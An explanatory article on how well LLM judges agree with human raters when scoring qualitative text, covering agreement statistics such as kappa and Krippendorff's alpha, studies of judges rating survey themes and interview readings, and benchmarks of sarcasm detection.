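# Why automated judges miss subtle, context-specific meaning that human raters catch in qualitative text

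## What is an automated judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An automated judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model used to score, label or compare text in place of a human rater. Employers use these judges on survey comments, social scientists use them on political texts, and medical researchers use them on counselling replies and clinical summaries. Much of this is qualitative text, which is free text whose value lies in its meaning, and it rarely comes with an answer key. Several studies find that the judges' scores match people's fairly well on average, but that people still notice things the judges miss, such as sarcasm, feelings that are implied but not named, and terms with a special sense in one profession. How far to trust either finding depends on how researchers measured agreement and whose scores they treated as correct.

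A visitor to a stadium might write in a survey, "Loved waiting forty minutes for a hot dog." Asked to score the visitor's satisfaction from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), most people would give a 1 or a 2. They know that nobody enjoys waiting that long for a hot dog, so they take "loved" to mean its opposite. Linguists call this pragmatic inference, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. An automated judge that gave the comment a 5 would have relied on a surface cue, the positive word "loved", instead of the visitor's meaning.

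An LLM judge can score this comment itself. It can also score a theme that another model has drawn from thousands of comments, such as "Visitors enjoy the food stands", on whether it is a fair reading of them. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of the second task. A Claude model condensed more than 13,000 employee comments into 70 summaries of three themes each. Human raters and five language models then rated, from 1 to 3, how well each theme's name, description and sample quotation fitted together. None of these ratings is a score of an individual comment, and a judge could do well on them without reading any sarcastic remarks, because the summaries may have left them out.

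Researchers tend to say "annotation" or "coding" when a model labels existing texts and "judging" when it grades another model's output, but they use the terms loosely and often conflate the two tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested both under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". Ten models rated model-written sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and the same ten marked a model's answers to exam questions right or wrong. Good results on one task are weak evidence about performance on the other.

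### The forms of judging and their origin

The name "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap way to rank chatbots and described three forms of judging that are still in use. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one text, as with the hot dog comment. In pairwise comparison, it gets two texts and picks one or declares a tie ("Which of these visitors was less satisfied?"). Reference-guided grading adds a model answer to the prompt, which helps with mathematics, but a model answer is harder to supply for a complaint about catering. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Single-answer grading scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may fail to separate texts that differ only subtly.

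Whatever the form, the judge usually works from a rubric, the same criteria and scale that a human rater would get. A rubric for the stadium survey might include "1 = the visitor describes a bad experience, whatever words they use." To sort text into categories, researchers instead write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for assigning text to it. Almost all of these instructions reach the model through the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found that 132 used prompt design. Only 18 combined several judgments into a single result, for instance by averaging several models' scores or taking a vote among them.

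The 2023 results did much to make automated judging respectable. On the opening questions of the test conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, were choosing between chatbot answers. Agreement rose as the choice got easier, from 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, and the lower figure is the relevant one for subtle meaning.

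LLM judges have since become more common than human evaluators in much of the research on text generation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used an LLM judge and 43% used human evaluation. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge, but only 254 of those (37.4%) checked it against human scores. Those 254 are under 8% of all 3,334 papers, a figure that Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly cite as the share of judge-using studies. The checks that do exist tend to focus on overall quality and correctness, and results are weaker and more erratic on finer criteria. In the social sciences, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists 93 papers on annotation by language model and reports that a large fraction recommend the practice without rigorous validation, while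 only 8 argue against it.

### Four measures of agreement

When researchers do check a judge, they usually report one or more of four numbers. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It is misleadingly high when one score is very common, because two raters who nearly always say "aligned" will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

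Here p_o is the agreement observed, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater kept handing out labels at the usual rate but without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two raters check 100 themes, each calls 80 of them "aligned", and they agree on 80 items in all. Only one set of counts fits:

| | Rater B: aligned | Rater B: not aligned |
|---|---|---|
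| Rater A: aligned | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: not aligned | 10 | 10 |

By chance alone, both raters would say "aligned" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the themes and "not aligned" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The table shows that each rater called 20 themes "not aligned", but only 10 of these were the same. If each rater had called half the themes "aligned", the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.60.

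Real studies show the same drop from raw agreement to kappa. In the survey study by Bedemariam and colleagues, the five judges agreed with the human ratings on 76% to 79% of items, but their kappas were only 0.34 to 0.44. One medical study in the review by Li and colleagues had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

When nearly all items fall into one category, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be near zero or negative even though the raters agree on almost every item. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and both *Measuring agreement among several raters* and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describe it. For example, if two raters each label 5 of 100 comments sarcastic and agree on 90 comments overall, their kappa is about −0.05. Kappa is more informative than the 90% agreement for someone who cares about sarcasm, because the raters did not agree on a single sarcastic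 comment.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and missing scores. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares 13 language models with human coders on texts from political science, gives it in plain form:

α = 1 − (disagreement observed within each text) / (disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels)

On an ordered scale, alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so ratings of 1 and 5 on the hot dog comment lower alpha far more than ratings of 1 and 2. As a rule of thumb, researchers often treat values below 0.67 as low.

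Spearman's rho measures whether two sets of scores put the same items in the same order, from −1 to 1, and ignores the level of the scores. If people give four comments 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, rho is a perfect 1 although the two never agree on a score. Rho can show that a judge is usable for ranking even when its individual scores are off. It cannot test whether enough data has been rated, although Bedemariam and colleagues describe it that way. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. As a judge, the small model Mistral 7B reached only 0.66 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rho of 0.98. A crude rule that looked for the reference answer inside the response ranked them about as well. Those rankings compare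 each model's average over hundreds of answers, though, so a judge can get the order right despite many mistakes on individual answers.

The choice of measure affects how strong the agreement looks. For Llama 3.3, one of the judges in the survey study, the same ratings give 79% agreement, a kappa of 0.39, a rho of 0.63 and an ordered-scale alpha of 0.60. Alpha is only 0.39 when it ignores the order of the scale, which suggests that many of the disagreements were only one step apart.

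### What an overall score hides

You can't tell from any of these numbers which items a judge gets wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 survey comments are sarcastic, and a judge labels each comment literal or sarcastic. It gets 912 of the 950 literal comments right (96%), but only 20 of the 50 sarcastic ones (40%). Its overall accuracy is still high, at 93.2% (932 comments), but a program that labeled every comment literal would score 95.0% without detecting any sarcasm.

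The average satisfaction score would barely show the problem either. If the judge gave all 30 missed comments a 5 where people would give a 1, and made no other scoring error, the mean over 1,000 comments would rise by 0.12 points. That error is small enough for a manager who wants to know the general mood, but a manager trying to find the angry visitors would miss more than half of the sarcastic ones.

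*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of the same kind, from tests of judges that look for safety violations. Of 1,000 items, 83 were violations. One judge was right on 90% of all items and found 57% of the violations; the other was right on 85% and found 76%. Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the judge that missed more violations. The paper recommends balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the success rates on each class. For the sarcasm judge that is (0.96 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.68, and for the program that always answers "literal" it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

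Such a judge also understates differences between groups. It multiplies the true difference in how common something is by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which for the sarcasm judge is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. If 5% of the comments from one stand and 15% of those from another are sarcastic, the judge will label 5.8% and 9.4% as sarcastic, reducing a ten-point gap to 3.6 points.

Collot and colleagues go further and reject kappa and alpha for choosing judges, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That is reasonable for their case, where they treat a set of gold labels as the truth. With a survey comment, though, the "truth" is a reference label, a score that somebody supplied and the researchers decided to treat as correct.

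### Where the reference label comes from

The writer is the most direct source for what a text means, since only the visitor knows for certain whether "loved" was a joke. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then gave the posts to other people and to five language models. Both groups matched the writers' labels poorly, with kappa between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion, though the models came somewhat closer than the human readers for most emotions. Writers' labels can show whether a judge recovers what someone meant, but a low score may only mean that the text didn't express the feeling clearly enough for any reader to recognize it.

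Ratings from lay readers instead show how a text strikes ordinary people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid crowd workers to score each sentence, ten per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, and used the combined ratings as the standard. The workers agreed well on sentiment (alpha 0.86) and less well on toxicity (0.68). Averaging works when readers give similar scores. But if six readers give the hot dog comment a 1 and four give it a 5, the reference label becomes 2.6, a score that no reader chose, and a judge that answers 3 will appear more accurate than one that detected the joke.

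Researchers turn to experts or trained coders for meanings that lay readers can't recognize. Expert labels can show whether a judge applies a professional standard, provided the experts share one. Experts often disagree, and the measured agreement then depends heavily on the scoring rule. In one study from the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, the same judge reached 0.83 agreement when matching any one expert was enough and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

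Low agreement with trained coders does not always mean that a model has coded badly. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three human coders and five language models apply a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from teachers. They measured overlap as the number of codes two sources shared, divided by the number that either had used. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two humans and 0.30 between a human and a model. Yet an outside expert who compared the code sets without knowing their source preferred the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. Only one expert made the comparisons, so the result needs repeating, but it is enough to make a low agreement score ambiguous.

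Other models are the cheapest source of labels to compare a judge against. Their labels can show that judges are consistent with one another, but they can't reveal a mistake the judges share. In the exam-marking task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, and settled the other 47 of 600 items by hand. The set-ups were unanimous on 429 items, so all of them were automatically counted as right on those items and none could have scored below 71.5%. The votes are probably sound, because the judges were given the verified answer. A survey comment has no verified answer, and if every model on the panel takes "loved" at face value, they will all give it a 5.

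## What do judges get wrong when they score readings of interviews and survey comments?

Much of the evidence that judges miss what people catch comes from studies in which the judge rates a language model's interpretation of what someone said. Bedemariam and colleagues tested this on themes from employee comments, and the judges sometimes overlooked a mismatch that people noticed. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested it on one-sentence readings of interviews with mathematics teachers. Their judge marked down some inferences that people found sound and gave full marks to some readings that people found poor. It is less clear how common these errors are, and how many of them come from the judge's instructions rather than the judge itself.

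### Mismatches that judges overlooked

The employee survey had one open question, which asked staff around the world to name one thing about work that senior leaders should know. The Amazon researchers grouped the answers by business line, and Claude wrote one summary for each of the 70 groups. The summaries contained 210 themes in all. The judges were Claude 2.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and two Amazon models, Titan Express and Nova Pro. On the three-point scale, 1 meant "not aligned", 2 "somewhat aligned" and 3 "completely aligned". The human raters scored the themes blind.

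Each judge agreed with human raters on 76% to 79% of the 210 themes (kappas of 0.34 to 0.44), leaving roughly 44 to 50 disagreements per judge. Bedemariam and colleagues report that in some of these the judge chose "completely aligned" where people saw a quotation that didn't fit or a theme that the text only partly covered. They suspect the judge went by general similarity of content while people compared the details. But they print none of the real themes and don't count how often the judges were more lenient than people, so the judges may sometimes have been stricter.

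Their appendix contains an invented example in which a theme called "Global Connections" has a two-part description: employees see the culture as innovative, and they value working with colleagues around the world. In the quotation, an employee praises collaboration with peers around the world but doesn't mention innovation. The judge in the sample output gives the theme a 3 and describes its parts as completely aligned. A strict rater could fairly give it a 2 because the quotation supports only half of the description, though a 3 is just as fair if the rater only looks for the main idea.

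The rubric names the three scores without defining how much has to match, so some of the disagreements may be about how strictly to interpret "completely." That would fit the alpha values for Llama 3.3, which suggest that many of its disagreements with people were only one step apart. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a judge missed the gap, which is a reading problem, or detected it but treated it as unimportant, which calls for a better rubric.

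The paper is also weak evidence about context, because raters could spot a misfitting quotation from the theme alone. Bedemariam and colleagues conclude that people may be better at "detecting subtle, context-specific nuances", but their task was closer to checking a summary for internal consistency.

A bigger omission is that the paper gives no figure for agreement between human raters, and doesn't report how many raters there were. Without that figure, readers can't tell how close the best judge's kappa of 0.44 came to human agreement. The judge would have been about as good as a second person if two people had agreed with each other at 0.45, but far worse if they had agreed at 0.80. Readers also need the figure to assess the abstract's description of the judges as "comparable to human raters" and its suggestion that humans catch more nuance.

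Human raters can disagree on such tasks, which limits how closely a judge can match them. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three people with experience in qualitative research rate participants in interview excerpts. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.67 for how talkative a participant was, but only 0.46 for how well the participant understood the questions. Human raters can also agree on a wrong interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, the study of teachers' messages, the outside expert rejected the human coders' consensus on several codes in favour of the model's interpretation.

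Bedemariam and colleagues emphasize that the judges agreed more with one another than with people. Kappa averaged 0.48 across the ten pairs of judges and 0.39 across the five pairings of a judge with the human ratings. Claude 2.1 and Titan Express agreed especially closely, giving the same score on 91% of items, with a kappa of 0.70. This would fit if the judges all tended to score by topic. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed more with people (0.44) than with Claude 2.1 (0.35), Titan Express (0.32) or Llama 3.3 (0.37). The highest and lowest raw agreement with people differed by only about six themes, which is too few to rank the judges or to support the paper's remark that newer models are not always better.

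### Inferences marked down, poor readings passed

Han and colleagues offer more detail because they print some of the cases. They split eight interviews with school mathematics teachers about critical thinking and AI into 712 excerpts. Five language models then wrote one sentence about each excerpt, with instructions to convey what the speaker was trying to express, "not repeat or summarize the exact wording". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences on five of the ready-made judging metrics in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service: Faithfulness, Correctness, Coherence, Harmfulness and Stereotyping.

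People rated only 60 of the sentences. Three evaluators, from a trained group of four, scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for interpretive accuracy (capturing what the speaker intended), nuance preservation (keeping implied or secondary meanings), and interpretive coherence (being a clear, well-formed sentence). The evaluators could consult the full transcript.

To find out where the judge and the people parted, Han and colleagues put the judge's scores on the same 1-to-5 scale and looked for the largest gaps. They print four cases, with both the excerpts and the readings shortened:

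| Excerpt | What the speaker said | The model's reading | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 693 | "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | An "astonished" interviewer is reacting to an amount | 4.89 | 2.00 (Faithfulness) |
| 86 | "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system frustrated the speaker | 4.22 | 2.00 (Faithfulness) |
| 153 | "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | "The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator" | 2.22 | 5.00 (Faithfulness) |
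| 710 | "So we're talking about a PD that" | "The interviewee discusses professional development" | 2.44 | 5.00 (Correctness) |

The judge's clearest error is on excerpt 693. Nobody in the excerpt uses the word "astonished", but "oh my god, that's a lot" can hardly be read any other way. The human average was 4.89, so of the nine scores (three evaluators, three criteria), eight were a 5 and one was a 4. The judge gave the reading a 2 because it "introduces information not explicitly stated". By that standard, "the visitor was annoyed by the wait" would be a bad reading of the sarcastic hot dog comment, since the visitor never mentions being annoyed.

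The judge's caution is easier to defend for excerpt 86. The reading adds a cause (the system was unreliable) and a feeling (the speaker was frustrated), and the judge objected that it "adds interpretation beyond original content". The printed excerpt is too short to show what "it" refers to or what went wrong, but the evaluators had the surrounding conversation and gave the reading a 4.22, so the inference was probably sound. The judge may have had the conversation too, because Bedrock passes along the prompt that the first model received, but Han and colleagues don't confirm that it did.

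Han and colleagues describe excerpt 153 as a case of "surface alignment", in which the judge rewards a reading for staying on the topic of teaching. But the reading also credits the speaker with "extensive experience", which nothing in the printed words supports. The judge gave it full marks and called it faithful to the speaker's statement, even though it had objected to "astonished" elsewhere as unstated information. Being too literal doesn't fully explain these scores, because the judge rejected a good inference in one place and accepted a bad one in another.

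Only the reading of excerpt 710 is a thin restatement in the ordinary sense. The excerpt mentions "PD", short for professional development, and the reading reports that the interviewee discusses professional development. The evaluators marked it down because the speaker was merely acknowledging a change of subject, not making a point about training. The judge gave it full marks for Correctness because it "accurately summarizes the speaker's point", although the instructions had told the models not to summarise.

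Four cases can show that such errors happen, but Han and colleagues picked them because the gaps were so large, and they don't report how many of the 60 readings followed either pattern. We can estimate a rough upper limit from the average Faithfulness scores. A score of 2.00 is three points below the maximum. Qwen 3's readings averaged 4.85, which is 0.15 below the maximum, so at most about 5% of them can have scored 2.00 or lower. For GPT-5.1, which averaged 4.57, the limit is about 14%. All of these models were instructed to go beyond the speaker's wording, so a judge that routinely penalised inference would have produced much lower averages.

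However, GPT-5.1's scores give some further support for the penalty. People rated its readings highest for both accuracy and nuance, but the judge ranked it behind Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout on Faithfulness. We would expect this if the judge marked down richer interpretations for saying more than the speaker did, though GPT-5.1 is only one model.

More often, the judge was too generous. Averaged over the main metrics, it scored all five models higher than people did, by an average of 0.91 points. The errors that Bedemariam and colleagues describe in the employee survey also came from overly lenient scoring.

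### Different questions for the judge and the people

All of these numbers come from a flawed comparison, because the judge and the evaluators were scoring different things. The evaluators scored how well a sentence captured intended meaning, while the judge used Amazon's general-purpose prompts. AWS's documentation page *Anthropicv2Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives those prompts for the second version of the model, but Han and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

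For Faithfulness, AWS has the judge estimate how much of an answer is free of contradictions and hallucinations, on a scale from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". The 2.00 that excerpts 693 and 86 received corresponds to "some is faithful", the second-lowest grade. Under AWS's rules, an unverifiable claim is a hallucination only if it contradicts the context or the task requires an answer based on the context, "like in a summarization task". An interview reading could be treated as a summary or as an interpretation. "Astonished" is an addition if the reading is a summary, but if it is an interpretation, the word contradicts nothing and should pass.

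AWS describes the metric as detecting information that is not in the prompt and that a reader could not easily infer from it. The judge's instructions are stricter because they omit the exception for easy inferences. A reader can easily infer astonishment from "oh my god, that's a lot", so the score for excerpt 693 looks wrong by AWS's description but merely harsh by the judge's instructions.

The Correctness metric suits the task even less. When researchers supply a reference answer, AWS tells the judge to think of correctness as it would for "a math problem, or a quiz question". When they don't, AWS uses a different prompt, which instructs the judge to check whether the response carries the same information as the reference response, although there isn't one. Han and colleagues mention no reference answers, so their judge probably received the second prompt. With only the excerpt to compare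 against, a judge could easily treat a close paraphrase as the ideal answer, which would explain the full marks for excerpt 710.

Coherence has a similar problem. The AWS prompt is about logical consistency, and it instructs the judge to give the top grade by default "if no reasoning is required". One sentence about what a teacher meant seldom contains any reasoning. The judge gave the top grade to 59 of the 60 sentences that people also rated.

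None of these metrics covers nuance, the criterion on which people gave every model its lowest score. Part of the 0.91-point gap therefore exists because the judge was never asked to score nuance. Han and colleagues tested a set of default metrics, and their results are a good reason not to take a high "faithfulness" score as evidence that a model has understood an interview. They would have had to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the evaluators' rubric to find out whether it could tell a good reading from a poor one.

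A small experiment in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) suggests how much the definition matters, even with a newer judge. The author labelled 20 answers to questions that the supplied material only partly covered, and found unsupported or added claims in 15 of them. RAGAS, a widely used package with its own faithfulness metric, scored the same answers using Claude Haiku 4.5. It found something unsupported in all 20, so it matched the author on 15 only because it flagged every answer. It treated advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the source text didn't state them. The study's own judge, which used a rubric written for the task, matched the author on 19. Twenty answers and one labeller are limited evidence, and the answers were not readings of interviews, but RAGAS's overly literal scoring is the same kind of error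 as the one in excerpt 693.

### Can the judge at least rank the models?

Han and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the overall scores. They consider the judge too crude to replace human raters but useful for eliminating weak models, and they suggest that a researcher in their position could have dropped the bottom two. The evidence is a Spearman's rho of 0.60 between the judge's ranking of the five models and the people's. The judge's score here is the average of Faithfulness, Correctness and Coherence:

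| Model | People's score | People's rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 1 | 4.82 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.94 | 2 | 4.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 3 | 4.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4 | 4.14 | 5 | 1 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 5 | 4.54 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For n models without ties, the formula is

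ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.60, as reported. Han and colleagues left Harmfulness and Stereotyping out of the judge's average after seeing that they mostly ran against the human ratings. Choosing metrics after the fact is risky, but here it changed nothing, because nearly every reading got the minimum on both and the ranks come out the same with them included.

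With only five models, a random ranking would reach 0.60 or better 17.5% of the time, because 21 of the 120 possible orders match the people's ranking at least as well as the judge's did.

The agreement comes entirely from the judge and the people both ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R+ in the bottom two. Among the other three models, the judge's ranking has a rho of −0.5 with the people's, because the judge placed their favourite, GPT-5.1, last of the three. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten.

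Gemini was also unusually easy to mark down because many of its sentences broke off partway. One reading ended with "that you recognize as evidence of mathematical". The 512-token output limit probably caused this, since a model of this type also has to fit its hidden reasoning within the limit. A judge can notice an unfinished sentence without any skill in interpretation. Without Gemini, rho for the remaining four models falls to 0.40.

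Dropping the bottom two could have been a mistake. On interpretive accuracy alone, human raters placed Gemini third at 3.61, despite its broken sentences, while Llama 4 Scout tied for last with Command R+ at 3.25. A researcher who cared most about getting the speaker's meaning right but followed the judge's scores would have dropped Gemini and kept Llama.

The human ranking is also uncertain. People rated only 12 sentences per model, and the models' sentences were about different excerpts, so a model's average depends partly on how easy its excerpts were. Gemini and Command R+ are 0.10 points apart on average, or about 11 points in total across the 108 scores each model received. A few harder excerpts could reverse that difference.

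The judge's scores for faithfulness and correctness also tracked how clearly a reading was written far better than whether it was right. Both metrics ranked the five models almost exactly as people ranked them for interpretive coherence (rho = 0.90), but their correlation with interpretive accuracy was only 0.21. None of these figures is firm, because they cover only five models and are among 20 such correlations. Gemini's broken sentences probably account for part of the 0.90.

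Han and colleagues instead recommend Coherence as the best guide to overall quality, since it had the highest rho with the human raters' combined score, at 0.67. That recommendation is hard to accept because almost every reading got full marks for Coherence. Command R+ and Llama 4 Scout, for example, differ on it by 0.003 points. Over 712 readings, that is about two one-point deductions, yet it counts as a full rank when rho is calculated.

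The evaluators' agreement with one another sets a modest standard for any judge. Han and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters fully agree and near 0 when their scores have little in common. It was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single evaluator, depending on the criterion, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three. The version they used assumes that the same people rate every item, but the three evaluators changed from item to item, and the usual formula for that design tends to give lower values. The paper gives no matching figure for the judge, because it compares the judge with people only through model averages and hand-picked cases. The judge may therefore have agreed with the evaluators on individual readings about as well as a fourth evaluator would have.

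### Newer judges with the people's rubric

The closest study with 2026 models avoids several of these problems, although its judges scored what interviewees said rather than readings of it. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, collected 343 interviews from 14 research projects. To check the judges, they had three annotators with experience of interview analysis rate each of 100 excerpts from five projects on eight measures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same excerpts, using the same rubric, preceding stretch of conversation and short project note as the annotators.

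The rubrics were also far more specific than "somewhat aligned". One measure, attributed meaning, concerns how much an experience matters to the person describing it. A response scores 1 if it gives no sign that the experience matters, 2 if it shows that the experience matters but not how, and 3 if it also explains the significance.

On this measure, the annotators had an alpha of 0.75 with one another. GPT-5.4 had an alpha of 0.87 with the median of their ratings, its best result on any of the eight measures. Averaged over all eight, alpha was 0.74 for GPT-5.4, just under 0.70 for Gemini and 0.70 among the annotators. On clarity, GPT-5.4 did about as well as the annotators (0.61 against 0.60), but Gemini reached only 0.48. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only read literally. They suggest that a judge given a precise question and some context can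 recognise personal significance in an interview about as reliably as a trained reader.

The comparison favours the judges somewhat, though. Ivey and colleagues compared each model with the median of three people's ratings but compared the people with one another individually. The median is steadier than any one person's rating, so a fairer test would check how well a fourth annotator matches it. Ivey and colleagues also chose the excerpts so that low, middle and high ratings were equally common. In an ordinary transcript, where one rating may dominate, the same judge could have a lower alpha.

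The remaining errors partly resemble those in the teacher interviews. Ivey and colleagues examined the five largest disagreements on each measure, 40 in all. In 10 of them, the interviewee gave a short reply such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really", and the judge scored it lower on most measures than people did. In another 19, the speaker used terms specific to a group or setting without explaining them, such as the "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war) that Marines mentioned. Short replies and unexplained terms may just be common in interviews. The paper doesn't report how often they occur in the other excerpts, so we can't tell whether they make errors more likely.

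Scoring an interviewee's own words is also easier in one respect than scoring someone else's account of them. A judge scoring an account has to tell how much an experience mattered to a teacher, and also notice when a fluent sentence attributes to the teacher something they never said. Ivey and colleagues didn't test whether judges notice this, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have caught the "extensive experience" in excerpt 153.

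## Can judges recognise sarcasm?

A judge that reads a sarcastic comment literally gets the meaning backwards, rather than losing only part of it, as happens when it reads an interview too literally. By late 2025, the better cheap models recognised nearly all the sarcasm in a set of clear-cut posts written by other models, while many small models missed most of it. Scores are lower on real forum posts and tweets, where the better general-purpose models have been right roughly 70% to 80% of the time. They take some sarcastic remarks literally, but they also call many sincere remarks sarcastic.

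### A clash between words and situation

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turn the usual definition of sarcasm into a formula. They score how positive the words are (M) and how positively most people would view the situation (E), both from −1 to 1. The gap between them is

D = M − E

and a remark may be sarcastic if M and E have opposite signs. In the hot dog comment, "loved" might give an M of 0.8 and a forty-minute wait an E of −0.6, for a gap of 1.4.

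A judge can tell from the words alone that a comment praising a queue sounds positive, but it has to know that people dislike queues to see that the praise clashes with the situation. "Loved spending forty minutes in the club museum" sounds just as positive, but it describes something people usually enjoy, so there is no clash and a literal reading is correct.

A clash doesn't prove sarcasm, either. Inoshita and Mizuno point out that exaggeration, humour and deception can also produce a large gap, so their system separately estimates whether the speaker probably meant the remark sarcastically. A visitor who ran into old friends in the queue may really have loved the wait, and a one-line comment seldom gives enough detail to rule that out.

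Sometimes the situation isn't in the text at all. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tweets with pictures, including one with the reference label "sarcastic" that reads "dad's handy work. can't tell at all." On its own, the sentence is a compliment on a neat repair, and only the picture can show that the repair was a mess. The situation can also be unclear when the surrounding conversation is missing.

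### Whose sarcasm counts

Datasets differ in whether they label the sarcasm a writer intended or the sarcasm readers perceived. A judge can do well by one standard and badly by the other, because readers sometimes miss intended sarcasm or see it in sincere remarks.

SARC, a large collection of Reddit comments, counts a comment as sarcastic if its writer tagged it with "/s", which some Reddit users add to the end of sarcastic comments. According to *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025), 1.3 million of the collection's 533 million comments are tagged, and another 2% are sarcastic but untagged. If that rate holds throughout, there are more than 10 million untagged sarcastic comments, about eight for each tagged one.

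So the tag covers only a small share of the sarcasm, probably the remarks that writers feared readers would take seriously. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for pragmatic inference, reports that models trained on these tags learn markers of sarcasm that differ substantially from how speakers intend it. The iSarcasm dataset avoids the problem by having people label their own tweets, but it is far smaller, with about 4,500 examples.

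Readers can't fully recover what writers intended. On a set of political comments from SARC, half of them tagged "/s" by their writers, five people matched the tags 83% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 85%. A 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 70% without any training on the task, where guessing would get 50%. When Gole and Miranskyy trained a Llama 2 model on thousands of the tagged comments, it also reached 83%, but it may have learned how "/s" users tend to write rather than how to recognise when a comment clashes with the situation.

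### Near-perfect scores on clear sarcasm

The best results for cheap judges come from ContentBench. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced this benchmark to test whether cheap language models can code text for social scientists. It contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. Each post is a sarcastic critique, a genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question, or a description of a standard scientific procedure.

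GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, with instructions to make them easy for a human expert but hard for a language model that relies on keywords. The sarcastic posts mostly paired lavish praise with weak evidence. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post independently, and Haman kept only those on which all three agreed.

Half the posts form a balanced set, with 100 from each category. The other 500 are all sarcastic, and Haman chose them because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had misread them. In September 2025, 59 low-cost models labelled all the posts using a short codebook. The results below cover some of those models, and the balanced-set figures are derived from Haman's overall scores.

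| Model | Hard sarcasm recognised | Balanced set correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.4% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0% | 71.6% |

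The ten best models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to nearly 100% of all 1,000 posts. On the hard set, 19 of the 59 models recognised at least 90% of the sarcasm and 14 recognised less than 10%. Model size matters a great deal. The three Gemma 3 models, which differ mainly in their number of parameters (27, 12 and 4 billion), scored 97%, 53% and 1%. GPT-5 Nano did poorly despite being recent, although Haman ran it with minimal reasoning.

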